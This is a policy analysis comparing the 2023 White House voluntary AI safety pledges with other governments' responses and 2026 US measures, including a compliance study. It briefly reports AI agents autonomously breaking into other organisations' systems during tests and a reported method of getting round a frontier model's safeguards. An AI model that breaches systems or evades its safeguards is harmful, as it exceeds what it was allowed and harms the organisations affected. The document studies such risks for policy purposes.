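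Testing before release was central to the pledges, and the decisive obstacle to requiring it was a lack of legal authority. No statute let an agency require safety tests for general-purpose models, set a standard for passing them, or block a model that failed. Nor did any statute let an agency require public reports about a model's dangers. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told the December hearing that the executive branch could not fully achieve the aims of Biden's order without Congress. This applied even more to tests that companies would have to pass. An agency would have faced the same obstacle whether it had 78 days or a year. Officials said they chose pledges because regulation was too slow. That was a good reason not to wait, but it understated the problem with testing, because no regulation requiring it was on the way.

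## What other governments and a later White House did under similar pressure

Other governments that became alarmed in the same months did not all turn to pledges, which suggests that hurry alone does not explain the American ones. The European Commission, Canada and the G7 were among those that asked for pledges. But Italy's privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT almost four months before the White House announcement, and China's binding rules on generative AI took effect less than four weeks after it. In 2026, a different American president faced a new wave of alarm, and his administration used both pledges and compulsion.

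Governments rarely disclose when their staff began work on a measure, so the times given here start from either the event that prompted it or the first public step towards it. Because these starting points differ, a gap of a week or two between cases means little.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Liguori and Foco (2023) noted in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* that the order, Decision No. 112, followed "vast media coverage" of ChatGPT, so the regulator acted amid the same publicity as politicians elsewhere. The restriction applied immediately, according to the authority's release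 in VareseNews' *Raccolta illecita di dati personali, il Garante della privacy blocca ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI responded by blocking visitors from Italy.

The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no evident legal basis for training models on so much of it. It also complained that ChatGPT gave out false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

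The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, could act within days because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had applied since 2018. The regulation lets each country's authority stop a company from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Garante had used the same power in February against Replika, a companion chatbot. The United States had no general privacy law of this kind.

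The order also led quickly to talks with OpenAI. Altman joined a video call with the authority on 5 April. On 11 April the authority set its conditions, and it gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet those on informing people, respecting their rights and establishing a legal basis for using their data, according to Garante privacy's announcement *ChatGPT*. The authority lifted the restriction on 28 April, after 29 days. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that OpenAI had by then given more information to Europeans, including people who didn't use ChatGPT, and changed some of its procedures.

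Carlo Blengino, whose comments appear in a mailing list message by Benedetto (2023), was perplexed that the authority had thought the matter too urgent to wait for its board to meet. The president signed the order alone, and the order did not explain why it was so urgent. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the full board took part in the decision of 11 April. The authority did not reach its final decision on whether OpenAI had broken the law until November 2024, 19 months after the first order.

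Italy's case is good evidence that a government in a hurry can compel a company to act if it already has a suitable law. Because the Italian case relied on a law about personal data, the Garante could make OpenAI publish a privacy notice but could not have demanded a test of whether GPT-4 could help someone make a weapon.

Regulators in the other EU countries had the same law and read the same news, but none followed Italy with a ban. On 13 April, the national authorities set up a joint task force to exchange information about ChatGPT. A fast order therefore depended on a regulator's willingness to act as well as its legal power.

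### China's interim measures

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but Chinese companies hurried to present rivals. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, and Alibaba announced its own model on 11 April. The same day, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI and invited comments until 10 May. The regulator and six other agencies published the final rules, called interim measures, on 13 July, and they took effect on 15 August, about four months after the draft.

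The agencies didn't need a vote in the legislature because they relied on existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The internet regulator also had recent experience with related rules. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and its rules on deepfakes and similar synthetic content took effect in January 2023.

The comment period led the agencies to loosen the draft. It would have made providers guarantee that their training data were accurate, which no developer of a large language model could honestly do. The final version required them to take effective steps to improve the data's quality. The agencies also dropped a requirement to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content, and exempted companies that did not offer their models to the public in China. A government can write binding rules quickly and still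 take account of the companies that have to follow them, at least when it also wants those companies to succeed.

China's generative AI measures required providers to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could sway public opinion also had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. An American agency could not lawfully have written much of this text. The assessment was mainly a tool of political control, and the measures contained little about the dangers raised in the pause letter.

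Chinese officials faced no opposition party or independent court, yet they took 126 days over their rules, seven weeks longer than the White House took over its pledges. This gives Zients some support. However, public comment took a month of that time, and another month passed before the published rules took effect. The revision took about nine weeks, close to the time the White House spent on its text.

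### Voluntary codes in Europe, Canada and the G7

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but in 2023 the Parliament and the member states were still arguing over the text. On 24 May, Thierry Breton, the single market commissioner, met Google's Sundar Pichai in Brussels and announced an AI Pact, under which companies would voluntarily follow the law's rules before they became binding. A week later, at a meeting of the EU and US trade and technology forum in Sweden, his colleague Margrethe Vestager promised a draft code of conduct within weeks. She said the AI Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, and that this was far too late.

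Vestager's reasoning was almost the same as Zients's, but she could point to a bill that would replace the promises, while the White House could only hope that Congress would write one.

The Pact was slow to take effect. The first group of more than a hundred companies signed its pledges on 25 September 2024, 490 days after Breton's announcement. By then the AI Act had been in force for almost eight weeks, although most of its duties applied later. The Commission probably could not ask companies to follow the rules early until negotiators had settled them, and they reached a political agreement only in December 2023. The Washington pledges could be made faster because officials and companies chose the content themselves.

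Canada was in a similar position. Its government had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger bill, and did not expect its rules to apply before 2025. In August 2023 officials began consulting on a code for generative AI to cover the period before then, and François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, presented it in Montreal on 27 September. The code committed signatories to six principles, including safety, fairness and human oversight. The first signatories included BlackBerry, Telus and Cohere, but none of the four companies whose chief executives had visited the White House in May, and Canada had less leverage than the United States over the largest American developers.

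The Canadian bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. Canada's code and the EU's Pact were both meant as interim measures until a law was in place, but only the EU passed its law, so a government's intention to follow pledges with legislation doesn't reliably predict whether it will.

The G7 had no legislation pending when its leaders agreed to start a process on generative AI at their Hiroshima summit on 20 May 2023. On 30 October, the day Biden signed his executive order, they published an 11-point code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems. The code largely overlapped with the White House pledges.

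The code had no list of signatories at first. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, opened a system through which companies could start reporting how they followed it. The G7 cannot pass laws, so it would have produced something voluntary with or without a deadline. The code is therefore weak evidence about urgency, but it shows that a voluntary text can take longer to agree than a binding one if seven governments have to approve the wording.

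The cases from 2023 suggest that governments compel companies where an existing law covers the problem and ask for promises where none does. This explanation fits the cases better than a simple rule that hurried governments choose pledges. Voluntary measures were not consistently quicker, since Italy's order and China's measures, both binding, took effect sooner than the G7 code or the AI Pact. But Italy and China are well known partly because they were fast, and the AI Act, which was also binding, took almost 1,200 days from proposal to entry into force.

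Another possible explanation is commercial interest. Italy was restraining a foreign company and had no comparable developer of its own, while the White House was dealing with firms it regarded as a national advantage. Prabhakar had called it fortunate that so many leading developers were American. This explanation fits China less well, since it imposed binding rules on its own companies, though it softened them first.

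### Washington's voluntary review of new models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable of finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. The US government had feared such abilities in 2023 and now had to deal with them. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) observed in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June followed heightened attention to the most advanced models' cybersecurity abilities.

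Trump signed the AI executive order after shelving a nearly identical one in late May, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Before the May draft, some officials compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", the phrase Max Tegmark had used in 2023 for compulsory approval. Both versions of the order ruled out compulsory approval.

The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a secret set of tests of models' cybersecurity abilities and to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30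 days before other trusted partners received it. The government and the developer would then choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The length of the review was negotiated. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. A 30-day limit in a voluntary scheme suggests that companies expected the scheme to matter in practice, since a company free to ignore the government would have had little reason to argue about the number of days. The subtitle of Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly describes a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications".

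Others thought the order was too weak. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders. He was glad that Trump had acknowledged a real threat but thought a voluntary order did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, warned that the next models would be more dangerous than Mythos.

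On 4 August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia agreed to the framework at the White House, 63 days after Trump signed the order and 15 days quicker than the 2023 pledges. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration did not publish the framework. Without a public text like that of the 2023 pledges, outsiders could not hold companies to it.

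Nolan learned about the framework from other reports and from a person familiar with the briefing. It apparently covered closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they were state of the art and a risk to national security, but did not clearly define either condition. It seemed to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worried Washington most. Two critics who wanted opposite things from AI policy both objected to the framework, though neither could see what the government had agreed to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and thought it would be more burdensome than Biden's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not protect the public.

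### The export control of June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration took the fastest binding action in any of these cases. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general sale. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was for a limited group of users. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

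The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone.

The clause in Trump's order against compulsory licensing did not prevent this. It only barred officials from reading the order's section on frontier models as permission to create a licensing system. Another clause left intact any power that agencies already had under other laws.

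Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards, which gave access to their full ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic, which had received only spoken evidence, disputed that this was serious. It described the method as essentially asking the model to read code and fix the faults, and said other companies' models could find the same faults without a workaround. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also wrote that government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

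The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that a particular export now needs a licence. The department can send one without publishing a draft or writing a rule for the whole industry. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The chip controls of 2022, by contrast, had taken well over a year.

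Officials had to stretch the law to move this fast. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the action the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The letter relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports that could help foreign military intelligence. That regulation concerns specific countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign national.

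A more basic problem was whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can be an export to that person's country. But a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this as a release of the technology is a considerable stretch, and that the legal backing for the letter was novel and uncertain. The Commerce Department's best reply would be that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers.

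The department's own earlier advice weakened its case. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of software over the internet was not an export, according to Mayer Brown. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had it. On 18 June, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, raised questions about what it called a significant new application of export law. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued.

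The department relaxed the control on Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners on 26 June and lifted it from both models on 30 June, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported. The control had lasted 18 days, and the lawsuit had been filed a week before it ended.

This episode complicates the claim that no agency could have blocked a dangerous model in 2023. In 2026 the Commerce Department used the 2018 statute, which was already law in 2023, to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon. But it did so indirectly. A company that knew its customers' nationalities could have kept serving Americans, so export law gave the government no general power to keep an unsafe model off the market. Nor did it let the government require safety tests or set a standard for passing them. In 2023, officials would also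 have had to argue that a chatbot was a military danger before any model had shown abilities like those of Mythos.

As in Italy, one official signed the order, and the government eased off within a month, before questions about the order's legal basis were settled. A government can issue a binding order very quickly when it targets one company and few people have to agree. Those conditions also make mistakes more likely, and the order may end before a court has time to correct them.

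Compulsion may also have made companies more willing to cooperate voluntarily. On the day the department relaxed the control, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. It called this a short-term step. The company may have agreed anyway, but unlike the seven companies of July 2023, it had just seen what the government could do to a competitor.

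### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The next alarm came during the summer, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In OpenAI's case, autonomous agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. By late September some industry leaders were calling for slower development.

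On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the one-page pact as making self-regulation the official response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check whether they worked, and a board committee at each company to study the results.

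Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. But nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the text said it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

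Much of the reaction resembled that of July 2023. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei both called the commitment a start, as Zients had called the first pledges. Rugaber and colleagues noted that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it "in many ways a positive step" that left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead. The promise of an outside auditor addressed one complaint about the 2023 pledges, that they left unclear who would check on the companies.

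By then, more than 1,160 days had passed since the first pledges. The EU had taken only slightly longer to bring the AI Act from proposal to entry into force. California had moved much faster, passing a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Three years was therefore enough time for a legislature that wanted a law, so lack of time can't fully explain a second set of federal pledges.

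The Trump administration did not offer it as the main explanation either. The June order began by condemning "overly burdensome regulation", and on the morning of the September meeting Trump promised never to stifle the technology. Duball described the commitment as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposed and on which Congress was at an impasse. Although Biden and Trump held nearly opposite views of regulation, both used voluntary commitments, Biden because Congress had not passed the laws he asked for and Trump largely because he didn't want such laws.

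### Whether each wave starts a new clock

Someone who thinks urgency explains the pledges could reply that officials faced different problems in 2026 than in 2023. In 2023 they worried about chatbots, false information and dangers that future models might pose. By 2026 models could break into well-defended systems, and agents had done so without being asked. A law passed in 2024 might have required careful tests for the wrong abilities. On this reading, each new generation of models brings a problem that existing rules do not cover, and governments have to start again with whatever measure is quickest.

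Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, made a version of this argument after the September meeting. He told reporters that changes in technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in a House task force's December 2024 report. If the report could become outdated in less than two years, a detailed statute might have too.

The argument that technology moves too fast for legislation is strongest for detailed technical rules. China's 2023 measures covered services that produce text, images and other content for the public, and did little to address an agent that attacks another company's servers. But legislators can avoid much of this problem by giving an agency a lasting power and letting it update the details. The Garante stopped ChatGPT with a regulation that legislators had finished years before the product launched. Congress could likewise have given an agency the power to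 require tests of the most capable models and let it decide each year what to test for. Johnson also blamed an "elusive" consensus in Congress, which is a separate problem from the speed of technology.

The problems were also older than this account suggests. The companies had promised in 2023 to test their models for cybersecurity risks before release, so officials had identified the danger three years before Mythos. Washington also caused some of the new time pressure itself. In 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed regular reports from developers, but the proposal lapsed after Trump revoked Biden's order, so officials had to build a new system for learning about advanced models when Mythos appeared.

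The rest of the reply still matters, because every wave brings some facts that nobody could have written into law beforehand, and a government needs a quick response to them even if it has good statutes. That explains why pledges keep coming first, but not why no federal law had followed them in the United States.

| Case | Trigger | Instrument | Start to effect | Legal power available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
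| Italy, March 2023 | Data leak and wide publicity | Binding order to OpenAI | 10 days from the leak | EU data protection law |
| United States, July 2023 | ChatGPT and its successors | Pledges | 78 days from the May meeting | None to require safety tests |
| China, August 2023 | ChatGPT and Chinese rivals | Binding interim measures | 126 days from the draft | Laws on cybersecurity and data |
| Canada, September 2023 | Generative AI, with a bill pending | Voluntary code | About 8 weeks from the consultation | None until the bill passed |
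| G7, October 2023 | Generative AI | Voluntary code | 163 days from the summit | None over companies |
| EU, September 2024 | Generative AI, with the AI Act pending | AI Pact pledges | 490 days from the announcement | AI Act, in force from August 2024 |
| United States, June 2026 | Reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | Binding export control | Same day as the letter | Export law, disputed |
| United States, August 2026 | Mythos and cybersecurity | Voluntary review framework | 63 days from the order | None for compulsory review |
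| United States, September 2026 | Break-ins by AI models | Joint Commitment | Signed at the meeting, drafting time unknown | No general federal AI law |

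## What the short deadline did to the pledges

In July 2023 seven companies made their pledges in a three-page document, finished 78 days after the May meeting. They did not promise to bring in an outside auditor, as the companies that signed the 2026 Joint Commitment did. If the short deadline weakened the 2023 document, its gaps should mostly be in matters that take a long time to work out, such as how to test a model for danger. The deadline would not explain gaps that could have been filled in an afternoon.

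### The eight promises

The table compares the promises in the White House text with what leading developers were already doing.

| Promise | Existing practice | What was new | Date, measure or checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Testing before release | Outside experts for every major release, five listed kinds of risk | List of risks, but no pass mark |
| 2. Sharing information about risks | Published safety research | A forum where competitors agree on standards | None |
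| 3. Protecting unreleased weights | Guarding trade secrets | A programme to detect insider threats | Specific safeguards, but no inspection |
| 4. Rewards for reporting flaws | Rewards for finding ordinary software bugs | Rewards for finding unsafe behaviour by models | None |
| 5. Marking AI-made sound and images | Early work on watermarks | A working mark and a tool to detect it | Starts when the company's own system is ready |
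| 6. Public reports on new models | Reports on abilities and some limits | Safety evaluations and effects on society | Anyone can read the reports |
| 7. Research on harm to society | Existing research and safety teams | Little that anyone could identify | None |
| 8. AI for problems such as cancer | Ordinary product development | Support for public education | None |

Testing was already common practice. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that companies also commonly published some information about their models and withheld the rest for competition and safety reasons. But the testing pledge went beyond common practice, because companies were to give "significant attention" to weapons, cyberattacks, what a model could do with tools or physical equipment, its ability to copy itself, and social harms such as discrimination.

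None of the eight promises ties the decision to release a model to these tests. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that companies did not have to brief senior managers on the results or let outsiders test the final version. The White House's introduction includes a duty to make products safe before release, but a company could find a serious danger, report it and still release the model without breaking any of the eight promises.

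The promise on model weights was more concrete. Companies would keep the weights secure, limit access to staff who needed it, and look for insiders who might steal them. They already had a commercial reason to do much of this, since training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, as Tim Fist noted for CNAS. The promise covered only unreleased weights. Paul Scharre called the line about releasing weights only when intended a gaping hole, but that line comes from the White House fact sheet. The commitments themselves contain no rule on when a company may publish its weights.

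The fact sheet also promised more than the companies did on watermarks. It said users would know when content was AI-generated, but the companies had agreed to this only for sound and images, not for the text that ChatGPT produced. They also exempted content that people could easily tell from reality and the default voices of AI assistants. The commitment covered only systems introduced after a company had developed its watermark, so each company in effect chose its own starting date.

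Some of the wording is very loose. Companies would "work toward" sharing information and "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children. This weakened what little legal force the pledges had. DWT noted that the Federal Trade Commission had treated broken promises as deceptive in the past, but the agency would first have to show that a company had broken one, which is hard when the promise is so vague.

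The pledge document lists five kinds of risk to test for, four things to include in a public report, and the kinds of synthetic voice that need no watermark, so the short deadline did not rule out precision. The companies were to make the commitments "immediately", but the document sets no date for finishing any of them.

### Which models the promises covered

Five of the promises, on testing, weights, rewards, watermarks and public reports, applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of models that a new one would have to surpass.

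This exempted the models already on the market and, as Fist pointed out, any new model that only equalled GPT-4. A company whose best model trailed GPT-4 could sign all eight promises and have no obligations under five of them until it had a model more powerful than GPT-4.

The clause contains no way to measure a model's power, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether a model qualified. It is also unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the time of each release. If it meant July 2023, the promises would gradually cover almost every leading developer's new models as the technology improved. If it meant the time of release, they would cover only models more powerful than any already released, and a company could release a close rival to the best model without any of the promised tests.

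There was a reasonable case for starting with future models. They might have dangers nobody had yet seen, and developers could plan the tests before training finished. Starting with future models also made agreement easier, because no company had to change a product it was already selling.

### What another 53 days changed

Officials had another 53 days to improve the text before eight more companies signed on 12 September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the revised version, applied the promises to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. This closed a large gap, because the promises had previously covered a company's new models only if they surpassed GPT-4.

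Most of the other changes were qualifications. Companies would share information in line with privacy laws and their contracts. They would consider the listed risks "where relevant" to a model's abilities and use, and their responsibilities would depend on their role in developing AI.

The revised text still had no dates, no minimum standard for testing and nobody to check compliance. This is the best evidence that haste does not fully explain the gaps. Officials had time to add a deadline for a progress report when they reopened the text, but they did not, so a few more weeks of drafting would evidently not have been enough. They may have been too busy with the executive order, or unwilling to renegotiate what seven companies had already accepted. The companies may also have refused.

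Other gaps were harder to fill. Nobody knew how to set a reliable threshold for dangerous abilities. The seven companies also disagreed about publishing model weights. Meta published the weights of some of its most advanced models, but most of the others were reluctant to do so, and Ee and O'Brien were not surprised that the announcement contained no common position. Watermarking text was technically difficult, and Caleb Withers of CNAS noted that people can generally defeat watermarks by altering the content, for instance by paraphrasing. Withers still thought leaving text out of the watermarking pledge was a missed opportunity to encourage research.

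Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation expected the pledges to give the administration a "victory lap moment", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. That description best fits the last two promises, because they required little that the companies were not already doing and it would have been hard to show that a company had broken them. The promises on testing and weights look more like sincere work done in a hurry, since officials who wanted only an announcement had little need to ask for insider-threat programmes or tests for self-replication. The lack of dates, however, seems better explained by a desire for publicity than by haste.

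### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues from Brown, Harvard and Stanford looked for public evidence that companies had kept their promises. They covered the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight promises into 30 pass-or-fail indicators based on excerpts from the text, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats.

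The researchers used only what companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. When an indicator applied to a specific model, they assessed the company's flagship model. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the researchers suspected that the first group's business practices were closer to the promises.

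| Promise | Average score | Most and least common evidence among 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Marking sound and images | 92% | 15 marked images, 14 marked sound |
| Public reports | 64% | 16 reported abilities, 5 reported evaluations of severe risks |
| Research on harm to society | 55% | 12 advanced safety research, 2 empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | 16 joined a forum, 2 shared non-public information with government |
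| Red-teaming | 35% | 8 used outside testers, 2 covered every listed risk |
| AI for major problems | 35% | 9 supported research, none did enough to help citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 7 added AI to existing schemes, 4 set up new ones |
| Protecting weights | 23% | 5 had secure storage, 2 had insider-threat programmes |

The highest average score, for watermarking, is partly an artefact of the scoring, because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks by default. The eight companies that did make them still averaged about 84%, the highest for any promise. The lowest average, for protecting model weights, depends on a similar choice. Palantir received full marks because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Giving it zero instead lowers the average from 23% to the 17% reported in the paper's abstract.

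The score for rewards is probably too low. The companies had promised either to set up a new scheme or to add AI to an existing one, but the researchers scored these as two separate indicators. A company that did only one therefore received half marks, even though it had kept its promise. If either one is counted as enough, half of the companies kept the promise.

A larger limitation is that companies got no credit for work they did not disclose. Salesforce carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no credit for them because the researchers found no evidence that the exercises covered the required kinds of risk. The companies had promised to publish their red-teaming procedures and reports on their models, but not proof that they had kept every other promise. Some had good reason not to disclose how they protected their model weights. A lack of public evidence is more telling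 for a reward scheme, because outsiders have to know about the scheme before they can use it.

The study also can't show that the pledges changed what companies did. Nvidia and Stability received their marks for outside testing because they took part in the red-teaming event at DEF CON, which both had agreed to by May 2023, months before they made the pledges. The researchers recommended that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they had done about each promise. Such a report could also have shown which work was new.

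### Whether vague promises did worse

Companies scored about as well on the vaguest promises as on the others, so the scores don't suggest that loose wording made promises easier to neglect. Companies earned 46% of the available marks for the vaguest promises, which were those on harm to society and on major problems. They earned 48% for the rest, excluding watermarking because many of its marks were given by default. The promise to protect model weights was one of the most specific and had the lowest score. One vague sentence about research and safety teams produced an indicator that 12 companies met and another that only two met.

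However, these scores can't establish whether the hurried, vague wording led to worse results. The researchers had to invent their own criteria for phrases such as "protecting children", and they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta received credit for its partnerships with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Specific promises were more often about security, where companies disclose less. Nobody had scored the companies before the pledges, and no comparable group had signed a tighter version.

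Vague wording may also have done damage by lowering the standard for keeping a promise. A year after the pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work. He said most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. On rewards for reporting flaws, he thought "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". The schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta qualified, even though they excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

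The two assessments even conflict about OpenAI. Transformer reported that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with models, while Wang and colleagues gave the company credit for including them. Wang and colleagues cited an OpenAI document from 2023, so a change to the scheme after Transformer's article is unlikely to explain the difference.

The companies had promised to pay attention to self-replication, a term precise enough for outsiders to check their conduct against it in a way they could not with a general commitment to manage risks. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not test for it specifically, but said it tested for autonomous cyber abilities, which might come first.

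### What later documents took from the text

The best defence of a quick, imperfect text is that later authors can improve it. Much of the July wording reappeared in the October 2023 executive order (Federal Register, 2023), which required developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected their weights. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, they also had to report the results of any tests they had done for four dangers that closely resemble items in the July list: helping with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replicating.

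The order also supplied much of what the pledges lacked. It set deadlines for the agencies, including 270 days for NIST's guidance. Instead of the pledges' phrase "overall more powerful", it used a threshold for the amount of computation in training, which was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Someone other than the developer would see the test results, though the order did not require companies to run tests.

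The administration was already working on the order when it announced the pledges, so the similar wording doesn't prove that one was the source of the other. Both may have come from the same discussions. Still, the order is strong evidence that officials wanted more than the appearance of action, because they added deadlines, a measure and a legal duty within 101 days of announcing the pledges.

In May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed similar commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, they promised internal and external red-teaming, rewards for reporting flaws, and safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights", a phrase from the July text. This time they also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, so a voluntary pledge could evidently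 include a deadline. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The 2023 pledges also included a commitment to protect model weights, even for companies that mostly did not develop models. Another set of White House pledges in 2024, on sexual images made or shared without consent, corrected this fault. Wang and colleagues noted that the 2024 pledges gave companies such as Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit the services they ran.

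Ee and O'Brien wondered in 2023 whether the commitments would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it. They served as a basis for less than 15 months, until Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Some tasks in Trump's order of June 2026 resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but developers no longer had a legal duty to report their test results.
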